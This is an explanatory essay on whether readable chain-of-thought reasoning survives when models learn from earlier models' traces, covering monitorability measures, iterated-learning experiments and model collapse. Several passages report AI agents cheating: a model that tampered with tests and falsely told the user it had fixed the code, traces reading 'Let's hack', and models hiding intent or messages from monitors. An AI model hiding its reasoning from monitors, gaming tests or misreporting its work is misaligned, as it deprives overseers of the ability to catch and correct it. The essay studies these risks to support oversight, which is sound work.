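# Whether readable chain-of-thought reasoning survives when each AI model learns from the one before

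## What is being passed on, and how its readability is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, and a single instance of it a reasoning trace. Given a hard algebra problem, the model may try a substitution, find a sign error, and go back before writing the solution the user sees. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as models showing their working.

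Developers also use automated monitors, usually language models, to check the reasoning traces of AI agents for signs that an agent is cheating on its task or pursuing something its overseers would forbid. Models are often open about such behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites traces in which misbehaving models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

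All of this depends on the text staying readable. Many models first learn to write out their reasoning by imitating traces that an earlier model wrote, so a reasoning style passes from one model to the next and may or may not stay readable.

### How a model acquires its style

Suppose a developer wants a model that solves competition mathematics. The developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word from a vast body of text (pretraining). It writes fluently but does not usually reason at length. The developer collects a few thousand readable worked traces and trains the model to reproduce them token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a round of it before reinforcement learning is called a cold start. In the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts many problems.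 A program checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers. The reward does not depend on wording, so a clear paragraph and a string of private abbreviations earn the same reward if both end in the right number. Finally, in distillation, the developer has the finished model write many traces and trains a smaller, cheaper model on them.

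The last of the three routes by which one model's reasoning reaches another is the best documented. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) describe the usual method as fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's reasoning and actions together, then show that the reasoning can be left out. They trained students on the teacher's actions with the reasoning block empty. When they switched thinking back on, the students acted like the teacher but reasoned in their own style. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, and to 35% when the training data also included short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. A student can therefore gain skill from a teacher without adopting its reasoning style. The strongest teachers are closed models that hide their raw reasoning, which means many students may never be trained on the reasoning style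 they are supposed to inherit.

A company can also do this with its own models, training a new flagship first on its predecessor's traces and then with reinforcement learning. In this case the student is normally more capable than its teacher, and it may find ways of reasoning that the teacher never used. Outsiders can rarely check this because they would need the raw traces of both models.

The slowest route is pretraining. Model-written text accumulates on the web and in datasets, and later base models learn from it alongside human writing, even though nobody chose it to teach style. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that model-written data can increase controllability, a model's ability to reshape its reasoning on purpose. This is some evidence that such data can affect a chain of thought at all. Controllability is different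 from readability, though a model with more of it is better able to write for an audience.

Whatever the route, each new model that learns from an earlier model's text counts as one generation.

### A trace can read well and mislead

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model, human or machine, can follow a chain of thought. Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects the factors that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it can observe.

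A trace can easily have one of these properties without another. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, imagine a faithful trace in French and a monitor that doesn't know French. They also give a real example of the reverse. A model received a coding task that was impossible by design, so passing the tests proved tampering. The model hacked the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix, and its trace didn't mention doing anything improper.

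A trace can also mislead by being wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models look for security flaws in code. One model claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, so that copying the string would overflow the space. This analysis sounds expert but is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. For a string of length *n*, the program reserves 2*n* + 1 bytes, which is enough for two copies and a terminator. Three judge models, given the code and a reference answer, all accepted the analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it. Over the whole test, the judges identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. The trace may still be faithful, since the model may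 have reasoned in exactly this mistaken way.

A reasoning trace can be perfectly legible and still be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists justifications that the model constructs after it has settled on an answer, text that only gives the model more computing steps while the actual reasoning happens outside the text, and messages hidden in the choice of words.

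Because nobody can yet read a model's computation off as a line of reasoning, researchers measure faithfulness through behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model predicts how the reasoning model will answer an altered question, and the score reflects how much the chain of thought from the original question improves that prediction. Monitorability allows a more direct score. Guan and colleagues multiply the share of true cases that a monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of innocent cases that it lets pass (the true negative rate, TNR):

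g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is, which matters when comparing models from different generations that cheat at different rates.

### Pressure on the text, and what may follow when it stops

Direct pressure is any reward or penalty that a developer computes from the chain of thought, such as a penalty for writing that the model intends to cheat or a penalty on the length of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalties on content push models to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them.

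Spillover is a change in the chain of thought caused by training that scores only the final output. Korbak and colleagues discuss it as indirect optimisation pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so if training makes answers more pleasing to a preference model (a model that predicts which outputs people will like), the reasoning can take on the same style. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect across training runs. Developers read reasoning traces to find exploits in their training environments and patch what they find, so the remaining exploits may be the ones that models did not write about.

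If a generation's traces are readable partly because of some training pressure, and its successors learn from those traces without that pressure, the style can persist, decay or drift. If it decays, it moves back towards the learner's prior, or what the learner tends to produce before it has seen the examples. If it drifts, it moves towards new usage that was in neither the examples nor the prior.

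Decay isn't necessarily harmful. A base model trained on human prose has a fairly readable prior, and returning to it could even undo a bad habit picked up from a teacher. The bigger problem is detecting decay, because when the teacher and the prior both tend towards plain English, the output looks the same whether the teacher's influence has persisted or decayed.

### The argument that readability is fragile

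Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

Models write out their reasoning for two reasons, necessity and propensity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a stack of layers as the model produces each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Models also tend to think out loud even on tasks they could do without writing anything. This propensity is weaker support for readable reasoning, since a habit can change.

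If a model needs its chain of thought to solve a task, the text must contain useful information, but people may still not be able to understand it, since a model could in principle give its tokens meanings of its own. Korbak and colleagues respond that pretraining leaves models with a strong "natural language prior", so they use the chain of thought much as people use language. This is an empirical claim about current models, and readability is fragile mainly because the claim may stop being true. Reinforcement learning on outcomes makes up a growing share of training, and unlike human text or human ratings, it gives models no reason to stay legible. In earlier experiments, language models fine-tuned on outcome rewards drifted away from legible English. Direct pressure on the chain of thought and spillover from other training can distort the text in other ways. New architectures could also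 remove the need for text by letting models reason at length in their internal numerical states.

In December 2025, OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps, then held roughly steady. Two runs are a small sample, and the company said that larger ones might differ. By late 2026, the results were worse. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and could complete far more tasks with no chain of thought. This second change makes the chain of thought less necessary, but doesn't necessarily make it less legible. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models but still legible.

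### Measuring legibility with a judge, and with a weaker reader

The easiest way to measure legibility is to have a capable model grade it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout) and had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply it. They graded only correct answers to hard problems, reasoning that easy problems need no chain of thought and that failed attempts may be confused. As a check, they deliberately corrupted good traces by encoding them or swapping in nonsense words, and the scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum.

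Real traces from five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9%. These scores are reassuring, but they make the models hard to tell apart. A trace can also score well on the rubric because it is easy to follow, even if the reasoning is muddled or has no bearing on the answer. Emmons and colleagues therefore added a separate score for coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a 0–4 legibility score of this kind for each major model. Jose's 2025 study of illegible reasoning also used an AI judge, which checked for meaningless text.

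A strong judge may follow leaps that would lose a weaker reader, so Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weaker model can use the trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each trace after every third sentence, gave the problem and the partial trace to a small model (Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B), and had it continue to an answer. Their score, first-order transfer utility, is the average of μ(*x*) over the whole length of a trace, where μ(*x*) is the small model's accuracy after it has seen the first *x* per cent. A trace that sets out its steps in order raises the small model's accuracy early, and so scores higher than one that skips the steps that matter and leaves accuracy low until near the end.

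The figures support a milder version of the headline result that the highest-performing models rank lowest in transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most accurate of the twelve at 81%, came tenth or eleventh (the paper gives both). But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the most accurate at 70% each, came first and third. Across all twelve models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was weak, at −0.35. Length had a stronger correlation with transfer utility, at +0.68. Models that wrote more gave the small reader more to work with, although the ranking largely held up after a correction for length.

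Transfer utility seems to track how reliably a weak monitor can catch errors, which matters to overseers, at least in mathematics. When Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model plant errors in the traces, a weak monitor's flags were much more reliable for models with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, there was no such link after the correction for length, probably because the small monitors did not know enough science.

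They also compared transfer utility with the scores of three reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Across individual traces, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.09 and +0.02. Training on such scores, like RLVR, would reward correct answers without encouraging or discouraging legibility. If a readable style survives this kind of training, something else must preserve it, perhaps its usefulness for reaching the answer or inertia from the cold start.

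The two measures can disagree sharply about the same model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility with the Gemini judge but 96.7% for coverage, and the judge noted cases where the trace omitted the derivation behind an answer. This is consistent with the model's poor results with the small readers, since its traces are clearly written but leave too much out. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, so it is unknown how closely a 1-billion-parameter model's difficulties resemble a person's. However, a ​model that small is in a similar position to a distilled student, which also has to make use of a stronger model's reasoning.

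## How languages change when passed down a chain of learners

A small model that learns from a larger model's traces is one link in a chain of learners. Researchers have long studied such chains in people, and most of this work concerns language. Children learn to speak from adults who learned the same way, so a language survives only by passing through a long series of learners, each of whom can change it slightly. Researchers use the term iterated learning for this process, in which an individual learns a behaviour by observing another who learned it the same way.

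A language learner, such as a child, hears only a finite set of sentences and has to work out from them how to say everything else. This limited sample is the transmission bottleneck.

A behaviour can pass through a chain unchanged. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) describes earlier experiments in which a chimpanzee or a child saw one of two ways to open a puzzle box, and each later individual learned by watching the one before. After as many as ten individuals, the last one still used the method that the first had seen. The method was easy to preserve, because there were only two to choose from and both opened the box.

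### An invented language and ten generations of learners

Kirby and colleagues wanted a behaviour with more room to change, so they invented an "alien" language for labelling pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle, in black, blue or red, that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. Each of the 27 pictures began with its own random label of two to four syllables. A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their labels and then typed a label for all 27. These answers became the language for the next participant, who studied a new random selection of about half of them. There were four chains of ten participants each. Participants did not know that the labels they studied came from earlier participants, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

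The first learners did badly because nobody can guess a random label, but later learners did much better. Kirby and colleagues compared each label with the previous participant's label for the same picture, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average difference fell by 0.75 between the start and the end of the chains. Some late participants reproduced their predecessor's entire language exactly, including the half they had not seen.

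The languages became easier to learn by losing words. By the third generation no chain had more than ten of its original 27 words, and by the tenth the four chains had two, four, four and five. The remaining words divided the pictures systematically. By its eighth generation, one chain used *tuge* for everything that moved horizontally and *poi* for everything that spiralled, with separate words for bouncing objects of different shapes. Someone who has seen a few examples of each word can label the other pictures. All four languages stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

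In a second experiment, with four new chains, Kirby and colleagues changed a single step. Whenever a word labelled more than one picture, they kept one of those pictures at random and removed the rest from the next participant's lessons. The participants did the same task as before and could not have known about the filter. This time the languages still had between 12 and 23 distinct words in the tenth generation, and copying still improved, with the average difference down by 0.43. The labels had developed parts. In one chain's ninth generation, the first part of a label gave the colour, the second the shape and the third the motion, with one exception. Nine such parts can name all 27 pictures, so such a language is both easy to learn and informative.

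Each experiment had only four chains, so the exact counts mean little, but the difference between two to five words and 12 to 23 is hard to explain by chance. The first experiment also shows that accurate copying is poor evidence that text is informative, because its languages became easier to copy as they distinguished fewer things. Similarly, a line of models could pass on its reasoning style very accurately while readers learned less and less from the traces.

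Two of the outcomes that matter for reasoning traces also occurred together in the first experiment. The vocabulary drifted, producing a word for horizontal motion that no one had designed. But the languages in all four chains became simpler, which seems to reflect a preference the learners already had.

### Why a chain of Bayesian learners returns to its prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain must end. Their learners choose among a set of possible languages, or hypotheses. Each learner starts with a prior *P*(*h*), the probability it gives to hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples. It then sees data *d* from the previous learner and applies Bayes' rule:

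*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

The result is the posterior, the probability of *h* given the data. *P*(*d* | *h*) is the chance that someone who speaks *h* would produce this data, and *P*(*d*) is the chance of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples a language from the posterior. If a language has a posterior probability of 80%, the learner adopts it 80% of the time. The learner then produces data for the next learner, who has the same prior.

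Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a given language in such a chain converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. Suppose that one generation speaks the languages in proportion to the prior. It then produces data *d* with probability *P*(*d*), and the share of the next generation that adopts *h* is the sum over all possible data of *P*(*h* | *d*) × *P*(*d*). By Bayes' rule, this equals the sum of *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*). Since the probabilities of all the data that a speaker of *h* could produce add up to 1, the sum is *P*(*h*). So once a chain matches the prior, it stays there. If a chain can also get from any language to any other, standard results on Markov chains (processes in which each step depends only on the one before) guarantee that every chain approaches this state.

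Intuitively, the first learner's language enters the chain once, while the prior affects every generation. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. It covers everything that affects that amount, including memory limits and knowledge from other domains. For a language model, it would include the effects of pretraining.

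There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which chains of people learned a relationship between two quantities. Within one to four generations, they arrived at an upward-sloping straight line, regardless of what the first person had seen.

### A worked example with two reasoning styles

Suppose a model can write its reasoning in a legible or terse style, and a marker helps tell them apart, such as a sentence that states the plan before the algebra starts. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a legible writer includes the marker in 90% of its traces and a terse writer in 10%. Each new model has a prior of 0.3 for the legible style, sees one trace from its predecessor, and samples a style from its posterior.

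If the trace shows the marker, the posterior for the legible style is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.794

If the trace lacks the marker, it is:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 0.045

A legible writer produces the marker nine times out of ten, so the chance that its successor is also legible is:

0.9 × 0.794 + 0.1 × 0.045 ≈ 0.719

For the successor of a terse writer, the chance of being legible is:

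0.1 × 0.794 + 0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.120

If *p* is the chance that one generation is legible, the chance for the next is 0.719 × *p* + 0.120 × (1 − *p*). If the first writer is legible (*p* = 1), the chances for the next three generations are 0.72, 0.55 and 0.45. The chance approaches 0.30, and each generation multiplies the remaining distance by 0.719 − 0.120, or about 0.6.

When each model sees three traces instead of one, the chain changes much more slowly. The evidence now points to the wrong style only if most of the traces are misleading, and a legible writer produces at least two unmarked traces out of three only 2.8% of the time. By the same calculation, the chance of having a legible successor is 0.92 for a legible writer and 0.03 for a terse one.

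| Generation | Chance of legibility, one trace | Chance of legibility, three traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| In the long run | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The three-trace chain takes about 43 generations to get as close to the prior as the one-trace chain does in ten. An observer who saw only the first few generations could easily mistake this slow decay for persistence.

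The figure of 0.30 is the share of many chains that are legible, and doesn't mean that each model becomes 30% legible. A single chain never stops switching between the two styles. With one trace per generation, it stays legible for an average of about 3.6 generations at a time and terse for about 8.3.

Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 possible languages. More data made the chains stay longer in each language but did not change how often each language appeared in the long run. Languages built from reusable parts became common only when the prior favoured them.

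### Learners who pick the most probable style

The result changes if each learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior instead of sampling one. In the example with one trace, a model that sees the marker always becomes legible, because the posterior probability of that hypothesis is 0.794, and a model that doesn't see it always becomes terse. A legible writer therefore has a legible successor 90% of the time, and a terse writer has a legible successor 10% of the time. In the long run, half of all writers are legible.

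Any prior between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same 50%, because within that range one trace always determines the learner's choice. If the prior is below 0.1, the learner chooses terse reasoning even after seeing a marked trace, so every model after the first is terse. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in their two-language example, where over a wide range of priors the outcome depended only on how much the languages overlapped and how often speakers made errors.

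Learners who pick the most probable style can also exaggerate a bias. Suppose that each model sees two traces. If only one has the marker, the evidence cancels out, and the learner always picks terse because the prior for legible is only 0.3. A legible writer therefore has a legible successor only if both traces show the marker, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A terse writer has a legible successor 1% of the time. The long-run share of legible writers is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 5%, far below the prior.

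Simon Kirby's later review, *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes a model in which learners had a bias towards regular grammar. The languages became much more regular than the bias alone would suggest. Making the bias stronger or weaker did not change how regular they became, but giving the learners less data made them more regular. For the same reason, a slight tendency towards terse reasoning could produce models that are nearly all terse, if each one had little data to learn from.

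It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can count as picking the most probable hypothesis. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. But a learner may not need to be Bayesian for a chain to behave this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient descent, because they too are imperfect both at learning and at reproducing what they have learned. The direction of change is therefore easier to predict than its size.

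### What communication adds

The participants in the first alien-language experiment only had to reproduce the language, not use it, and a language with two words is easy to reproduce. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) argues that structured language comes from a trade-off between learning, which favours simple languages, and communication, which favours languages that can express distinctions.

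In one experiment, two people learned the same labels for pictures of three shapes in four textures. They then played a game over networked computers in which one sent a label and the other used it to pick the right picture out of a set. A new pair then learned the labels that one of the players had used at the end. Over the generations, the labels developed one part for the shape and another for the texture. When the same two people played throughout, their language stayed close to the random one they had started with, in which each picture had an unrelated label. Linguists call such a language holistic.

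The 2008 experiment and a simulation in the 2015 study both covered the third combination, new learners with no communication. In the simulation, the language collapsed into a single word for everything, which linguists call a degenerate language.

An earlier model, in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013), separates the pressures more cleanly. It simulated learners with four meanings and four possible words, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible languages. The learners' prior favoured languages with a short description. If a word could refer to *a* of the meanings in play, the speaker's tendency to use it was multiplied by (1/*a*)^γ. Ambiguity therefore had no effect when γ = 0, while at γ = 3 a word that fitted two meanings had one-eighth the weight of an unambiguous one.

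| Learners | Penalty for ambiguity | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| A new pair each generation | None (γ = 0) | Degenerate: one word for everything |
| The same pair throughout | Strong (γ = 3) | Holistic: an unrelated word for each meaning |
| A new pair each generation | Strong (γ = 3) | Structured: words built from reusable parts |

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, argue that languages can become structured without new learners. They agree that structure requires pressure towards both simplicity and expressiveness, but argue that ordinary communication can supply both. The pairs in the 2015 experiment had one partner each and a small, fixed set of pictures, so they could memorise the labels. Raviv and colleagues put people in groups of four, had them talk to each partner in turn, and kept adding new things to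 describe. The groups developed structured languages without any new members. A language may therefore become more systematic within a single generation if its users have enough different partners and topics.

### Who reads a chain of thought

In the picture game, the pair fails if the partner misunderstands the label and chooses the wrong picture. During RLVR, a model can earn the reward with a trace that only it can use. Whether a person or monitor can follow the trace doesn't affect training unless the developer scores the trace or uses that reader's judgement to choose training examples.

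A model in this kind of training is like a pair that stays together, except that both partners are the same network. Such a pair can communicate well with labels that mean nothing to anyone else. Similarly, the model's text should stay expressive enough for the model to reach the answer, but outsiders may not be able to read it.

On the other hand, the pairs in the 2015 experiment mostly kept the language they began with. A model that starts reinforcement learning with readable English might do the same, because the English already works. This argument is weaker for models than for people, since reinforcement learning tries many variations and reinforces those that earn more reward.

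In distillation, the student model has to learn a reasoning style from examples, as a new participant in a chain of learners does. This should favour styles that are regular and easy to predict. But a regular code can still be hard for people to follow, so human readers benefit only if what makes a trace easy for the student also makes it easy for them. This is plausible if the student was trained mostly on human text.

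### Where models differ from people in a chain

Participants in the alien-language experiments learned from 14 labels, while a model may learn from thousands of traces. With even ten traces per generation, the chance of legibility in the worked example is still about 0.98 after ten generations, and it takes more than 300 generations to move halfway to the prior. With thousands of clear examples, the prior would have almost no effect on any realistic timescale. Kirby's review describes a comparable result for drawings passed down a chain of people. The drawings became steadily simpler when people copied them from memory. When people could look at the original while copying, the drawings still changed but stayed as complex as before.

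A large training set can still leave a bottleneck in some areas. It may contain thousands of examples of how to set out an algebra problem and none of how to reason through a dispute between two customers. Where examples are lacking, the student must rely on its prior, so a style could persist in mathematics and decay elsewhere. The theoretical results also depend on how much each generation sees. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language evolution with *n* possible languages and training sessions of fixed length, in which a chain stops learning anything new after roughly log *n* × log log *n* rounds. The paper proposes a different training scheme that keeps the prior from taking over.

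A model trained largely on human writing may also have a prior that favors readable reasoning. If the prior for the legible style in the worked example is 0.9 instead of 0.3, even a chain that starts from a terse writer has a 0.55 probability of using the legible style after one generation and 0.85 after three. But the proof of convergence assumes that all learners share the same prior, and successive models do not. Developers change the architecture and the pretraining data, which contains a growing amount of model-written text, so the prior that the chain converges towards may change from one model to the next.

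Developers also choose which traces to pass on, much as Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguous words in their second experiment. Suppose that a developer in the worked example, with the prior back at 0.3, discards every trace that lacks the marker. A learner that doesn't account for this filter has a 0.79 chance of being legible in each generation with one trace, and a chance above 0.99 with three. So a filter can easily outweigh the prior. However, it selects only for the marker, so a terse writer's occasional marked traces also pass. If the marker is a poor guide to whether people can follow the reasoning, the filter will preserve marked traces whether or not people can follow them.

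The most important difference is that people in these experiments pass on what they have just learned, whereas a model may go through reinforcement learning between learning a style and teaching it. If this training turns a legible model terse one time in ten and never does the reverse, the long-run chance of legibility in the worked example falls from 0.30 to 0.23 with one trace per generation, to 0.15 with three, and to less than 0.01 with ten. More traces make the outcome worse because a terse model's successor is less likely to become legible again. With one trace, the successor has a 12% chance of being legible, because the prior can override weak evidence. With ten, that chance is below 0.1%, so almost every loss is permanent.

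Alternating between copying and reward training need not have this effect. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* cites experiments in which a method called seeded iterated learning adapted a model to a specific task while preserving the language structure it had acquired in pretraining. Developers can also go back to the first generation's text, which a chain of people cannot do. If every new model in the example learned from ten of the original legible traces instead of its predecessor's, the losses from reward training would not accumulate, and about 90% of the models in each generation would be legible.

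## Language models trained on text written by earlier models

Like a participant in the alien-language experiments, a language model that trains on another model's output sees only a sample. Research on chains of such models began with the worry that if new models learn from web pages that older models wrote, rare words and facts may disappear a few at a time. Researchers call this model collapse.

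### How rare forms disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the process with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose faces come up as often as they did in those rolls. If no 2 appeared, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die made from its rolls. The chance of rolling no 2 in ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and the chance of missing at least one face is about 73%.

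The loss compounds because each new die starts from a narrower range than the last. One measure of variety is the chance that two rolls of the same die show different numbers, which is 83% for a fair die. Making a new die from *n* rolls of the last one multiplies this chance, on average, by 1 − 1/*n*. With ten rolls per die, the average chance falls to 29% after ten dice, and eventually every die shows a single number. With 1,000 rolls per die, it is still above 82% after ten dice.

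The same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces. Suppose that a model admits to guessing in one trace out of 1,000. A developer who collects 1,000 traces has a 37% chance of getting no such admission. With 10,000 traces, that chance is close to zero. Loss can also occur when the sample is good. As *RAG Collapse* explains, a model may represent the sample badly because it lacks capacity or because training fails to find the best weights.

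Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, in which models trained on their own output lost diversity and eventually wrote text that did not resemble the original data. That result is now best read as a warning about an extreme case. Developers usually keep their human-written text when they train a new model, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse did not occur when model-written data accumulated alongside human data instead of replacing it. Seddik, Chen and colleagues, in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), reached a similar conclusion from a statistical model of language. Collapse was unavoidable when they trained on model-written data alone, but avoidable if the amount of model-written data stayed below a maximum that they estimated.

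Some researchers dispute how much keeping human data helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted with mixed data and another which argues that accumulation only delays it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can also leave the final model worse than one trained on human data alone. Researchers disagree partly because they have used at least eight definitions of collapse. By some of these, a model has avoided collapse if its errors stop growing, even if it has become worse. Keeping human data in the mix seems to limit the damage but not prevent it.

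This remedy is harder to apply to reasoning traces. People rarely write down every false start, so there is little human text of the same kind to keep. But collapse is a loss of variety, and a model that always reasons in the same few phrases could still be easy to follow.

### A test of iterated learning on two language models

Statistical accounts of collapse predict that rare forms disappear first, but they give little detail about which kinds of linguistic structure disappear, or in what order. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* used iterated learning to make five predictions that were more specific, and tested them on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

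The experiment began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and a fresh copy of the original base model trained on them. Every learner had the same prior, as in Griffiths and Kalish's proof, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next. Each run lasted ten generations, and each condition had five runs.

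| Prediction | Result for LLaMA-2 after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions go before common ones, along a curve that also fits people | The rarest quarter kept 32% of their variety and the commonest quarter 88%, close to the human curve |
| Grammar becomes more regular | Regular verb forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, with similar rises in German and Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context go before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
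| Structure becomes more systematic, then less | A score for this rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| The range of words narrows | The active vocabulary fell from 28,412 words to 14,209 |

The structure score, which measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms, rose and then fell. This is the most important result because ordinary statistical decay would cause only a fall. According to the theory, learners first make the language more systematic by removing inconsistencies. Without a need to communicate, they then lose useful distinctions, as in the first alien-language experiment.

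Two controls tested this explanation. The early rise might only have come from cleaning up messy human text, so the researchers also started chains from an artificial corpus with no irregular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by generation 3, then fell to 0.33, close to where the other chains ended. They also compared keeping a random 70% of the passages for the next generation with keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest for whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarisation. After ten generations the score was 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. A judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result, 0.47.

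Mistral-7B showed the same rise and fall, also peaking at generation 3. When the researchers cut the number of passages to 5,000, the peak came at generation 1 or 2, which fits the idea that a narrower bottleneck speeds up change.

The paper reports that all five predictions held, but some of the details did not. It predicted that random filtering would slow the collapse somewhat, but found no significant difference from no filtering on any of its measures. A summary in its appendix predicts that basic sentence patterns will disappear before forms such as passives and comparatives, but the passives and comparatives disappeared first, after 6.1 generations on average. The narrower claim in the main text, that context-dependent constructions disappear before basic sentence patterns, did hold.

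The control with regular text is also weak, because the case against the clean-up explanation depends entirely on a rise of 0.02, while the five runs of the main experiment ended between 0.29 and 0.33. The paper also treats a falling Zipf exponent as a sign of narrowing. This exponent describes how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones, and a lower value normally means that words are used more evenly, so the shrinking vocabulary is better evidence of narrowing.

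The filter result is the most relevant one for reasoning traces. The quality filter kept the language structured by rewarding text that another reader could use. A developer who keeps only traces with correct answers checks whether the writer reached the answer, not whether a reader could use the text. Such a filter might also preserve structure if structure helps the model solve problems, but this experiment did not test that. Rhetorical questions and clefts (sentences like "it was the sign that was wrong") were among the first features lost. These help a reader see what is at issue, and a model reasoning for itself may not need them.

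### Chains without any training

Researchers can also build a chain from a single model without changing its weights. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths did this to infer what GPT-4 expects before it sees any evidence. In one task, they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they picked a random age between 1 and 80 for the next question. As in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, the effect of the starting point disappears over many steps. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, and most settled within 2 to 11 steps.

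The method can reveal a tendency that is hard to see in single answers. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads in another 100. The next ten flips came from a coin with the estimated bias. Each estimate was fairly close to the evidence, but over the chains the estimates moved towards 0% and 100%. People show the same pattern in comparable experiments.

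It is less certain that the chains recover a prior that GPT-4 uses. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with separate questions about whether a protein turns a gene on or off. A Bayesian model with the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's answers only slightly better than one with a flat prior when the protein turned the gene on (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). The advantage was larger when the protein turned it off (0.79 against 0.72), although the average error was slightly larger too.

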